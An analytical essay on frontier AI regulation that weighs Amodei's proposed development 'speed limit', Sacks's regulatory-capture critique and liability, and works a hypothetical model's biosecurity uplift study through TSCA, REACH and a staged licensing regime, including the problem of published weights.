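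According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), developers would have to assess every frontier model when they started training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would then test it, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei would pace frontier development by holding back any model that crosses a capability threshold without matching safeguards. In September he also considered a cap on the compute companies use for research, but he now prefers the thresholds because they reward safety work. Parekh describes the combination as close to a licence to train. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary decisions made in secret. Anthropic has reason to care about this because the June export directive cut many users off from its models.

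The speed limit would stop a new model from helping build its successors for 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January, and during the delay it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

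Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short and imagines AI going through six more generations once it starts to improve itself rapidly. A 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because the previous model could continue the research during each wait.

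Others object that the plan would protect Anthropic from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls it regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out rivals. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report the argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a start-up earning $40 million, but only about 0.03% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was heading for in August.

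According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, Amodei had answered an earlier version of this charge that month by saying that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. The start-up would pay nothing under such an exemption. But VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. Cheap screening tests for all developers would cover these models better than a revenue threshold would.

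The regulatory capture objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits and resident evaluators favour large companies if the threshold is low, but a waiting period hurts the leading developer most, because its rivals can catch up while it waits.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. The main limit of liability is that a company worth $1 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Amodei wants both. He says that obeying AI regulation should not shield a company from lawsuits, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Medicines in the United States are subject to both regulation and lawsuits.

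### One model under five regimes

Suppose a developer has trained a model that it expects to replace after six months. Nobody knows whether the model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. To find out, the developer recruits 100 people with no training in biology and asks them to work through a harmless version of the task. Of the 50 who can use the model, 15 succeed (30%), compared with 11 of the 50 who can use only the internet (22%).

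The model seems to raise the success rate by 8 percentage points, but with so few people in the study, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 9-point reduction to a 25-point increase. If experts regard a 10-point increase as dangerous, the study has neither shown nor ruled out an increase of that size.

The staged mixture in the last row of the table below is hypothetical. Under it, developers must register a model and run screening tests before using it internally. If the model does well on a screening test for a dangerous ability, it needs a full study. If that study doesn't rule out the danger, the developer needs permission for a general release. The regulator has 30 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the developer may offer the model, but only to vetted users and only on the developer's own computers.

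| Regime | What the developer files | Who decides | How long it takes | If the evidence stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA of 1976 | A notice, with any test results it already has | The regulator, if it acts in time | 90 days, or 180 with an extension | Release goes ahead unless the regulator steps in |
| US new-chemical review since 2016 | The same notice | The regulator | 90 days in law, often over a year in practice | The regulator must restrict the model |
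| REACH registration | Standard test results and its own risk assessment | The developer; the regulator checks only that the file is complete | Three weeks | Release goes ahead |
| REACH authorisation | Nothing until authorities list the model, then a case for each use | Authorities decide on listing, the Commission on permission | Years | The model stays off the list, so release goes ahead |
| Staged mixture | Registration, screening results and the full study | The regulator | 30 days for a first decision | Vetted users only |

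Under the 1976 law, the developer would have been better off not running the study, because it has to hand over only the results it has. The regulator could still intervene, but EPA took some action on only about 11% of new chemicals. Once the model was on sale, the regulator would have to write a rule before it could demand a larger study. Writing such rules took EPA years, and this model will last only six months.

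The review that Congress introduced in 2016 would lead to a more cautious decision. The regulator could let the developer sell to vetted users and require a larger study before anyone else gets access, without having to show that the model is dangerous. But the model could be obsolete before a review as slow as EPA's ended. Almost any general-purpose model also "may present" some serious risk, so the regulator might restrict them all, and developers would then gain little by testing more.

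Under REACH registration, the standard list of tests might not include a virus study. If it did, the developer would file the result, describe its safeguards and start selling three weeks later. Authorities could ask for another study afterwards, or propose a restriction, which would take years.

REACH authorisation puts the heaviest burden on companies, but it would not start on the current evidence. To list the model, authorities would need a recognised hazardous property or scientific evidence of "probable serious effects", and an estimate that runs from −9 to 25 points doesn't show that such effects are probable. If a later study did get the model listed, the developer would have to prove that no suitable alternative existed, and would probably fail because last year's model could do most of the same tasks. But the developer could keep selling the model while its application was pending,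 just as companies kept using chromium trioxide for more than three years while theirs were pending.

In the staged mixture, the regulator decides on day 30 that the study can't exclude the danger, and limits the model to vetted users. The developer now has a reason to pay for a better study. It tests 800 people, half of them with the model. Suppose 26% succeed with it and 24% without. The plausible range for the difference is now −4 to 8 percentage points, which excludes a dangerous increase, so the developer can release the model to everyone about three months after first applying.

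The larger study could also find 33% against 24%, with a plausible range of 3 to 15 points for the difference. The model then clearly gives some help, but nobody can say whether that help is dangerous. Under the staged rules, the developer loses. It keeps its vetted customers, but the public has to wait for a successor with better safeguards. This is hard on the developer if the true figure is 5 points, though it loses only part of a six-month market.

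### The same model with downloadable weights

Now suppose the developer published the model's weights before anyone ran the virus study. The two US regimes would treat the model as an existing product. Under the 1976 law, the regulator would have to prove an unreasonable risk and show that no milder measure would be enough. Under the 2016 amendments, the review of new chemicals wouldn't apply, and the rules for existing ones allow three years for an evaluation and two more for a restriction.

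REACH registration would require a file from the developer, but not from everyone who had copied the model. Authorisation covers each use of a listed product, so in theory every user would need permission. Even if users such as hospitals applied for it, someone who wanted to make a virus would not.

In the staged mixture, the regulator could tell the developer and the main download sites to stop offering the model. It could also tell companies that run the model for customers to add filters. These measures would slow the spread of new copies but would not remove existing ones.

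*Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937, before the FDA had to approve medicines, an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons. The inspectors could tell when they had recovered all of it, but this would be impossible with a published AI model because nobody can count the copies.

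A staged regime should therefore treat publishing a model's weights as a separate release that needs stronger evidence. In the example, the first study would be enough for release to vetted users but not for publication. The drawback is that researchers and small companies that depend on downloadable models would get them months later.

### How these regimes fail

The effect of overloading the regulator depends on the regime. Under the 1976 law, a company could sell its chemical even if nobody had time to read its notice. Since 2016, the company has had to wait for a review, which is hardest on a new company with nothing else to sell. The staged mixture avoids both results by letting the developer serve vetted users if the regulator is late.

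The staged mixture also sends fewer models to the regulator. If there were thirty new models a year and a third needed permission, three teams working at METR's pace could do the reviews, compared with seven if every model needed one. This advantage may not last, because as models improve, fewer will pass the screening tests without needing a full study, and fewer full studies will be able to rule out a danger. The staged mixture would then require a licence for every frontier model, and the regulator would need all seven teams.

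The typical failure of REACH registration is that companies file on time but submit poor data, and the virus study shows why. If an unclear result means release, the developer has a reason to test only 100 people, because a larger study costs more and might reveal a risk. Limiting release after an unclear result gives the developer a reason to test 800. Even then, it can choose testers who don't try hard to get dangerous help from the model, so the regulator would have to repeat some tests itself or have its own evaluators present.

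A compute threshold can become too low to single out frontier models and, at the same time, too high to catch dangerous ones. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports David Sacks's complaint about a draft bill, which he attributes to Anthropic, that would treat any model above 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. The leading models now use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks is right that a model at the threshold is no longer near the frontier. But because methods keep improving, a regulator that raised the threshold to keep up with the frontier would exempt smaller models just as they became dangerous. Screening tests would not have this problem if someone kept updating them.

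Established companies can benefit from any of these regimes even if they didn't write the rules, as makers of old chemicals did when TSCA grandfathered their products. In the staged mixture, leading developers would be most likely to capture the regulator through the tests, because they know the most about testing and would help write them. They could choose tests that their own models pass easily or that only their own staff know how to run. Publishing the methods and paying independent researchers to design some of the tests would reduce this risk, although the regulator couldn't publish everything about tests for the most dangerous abilities.
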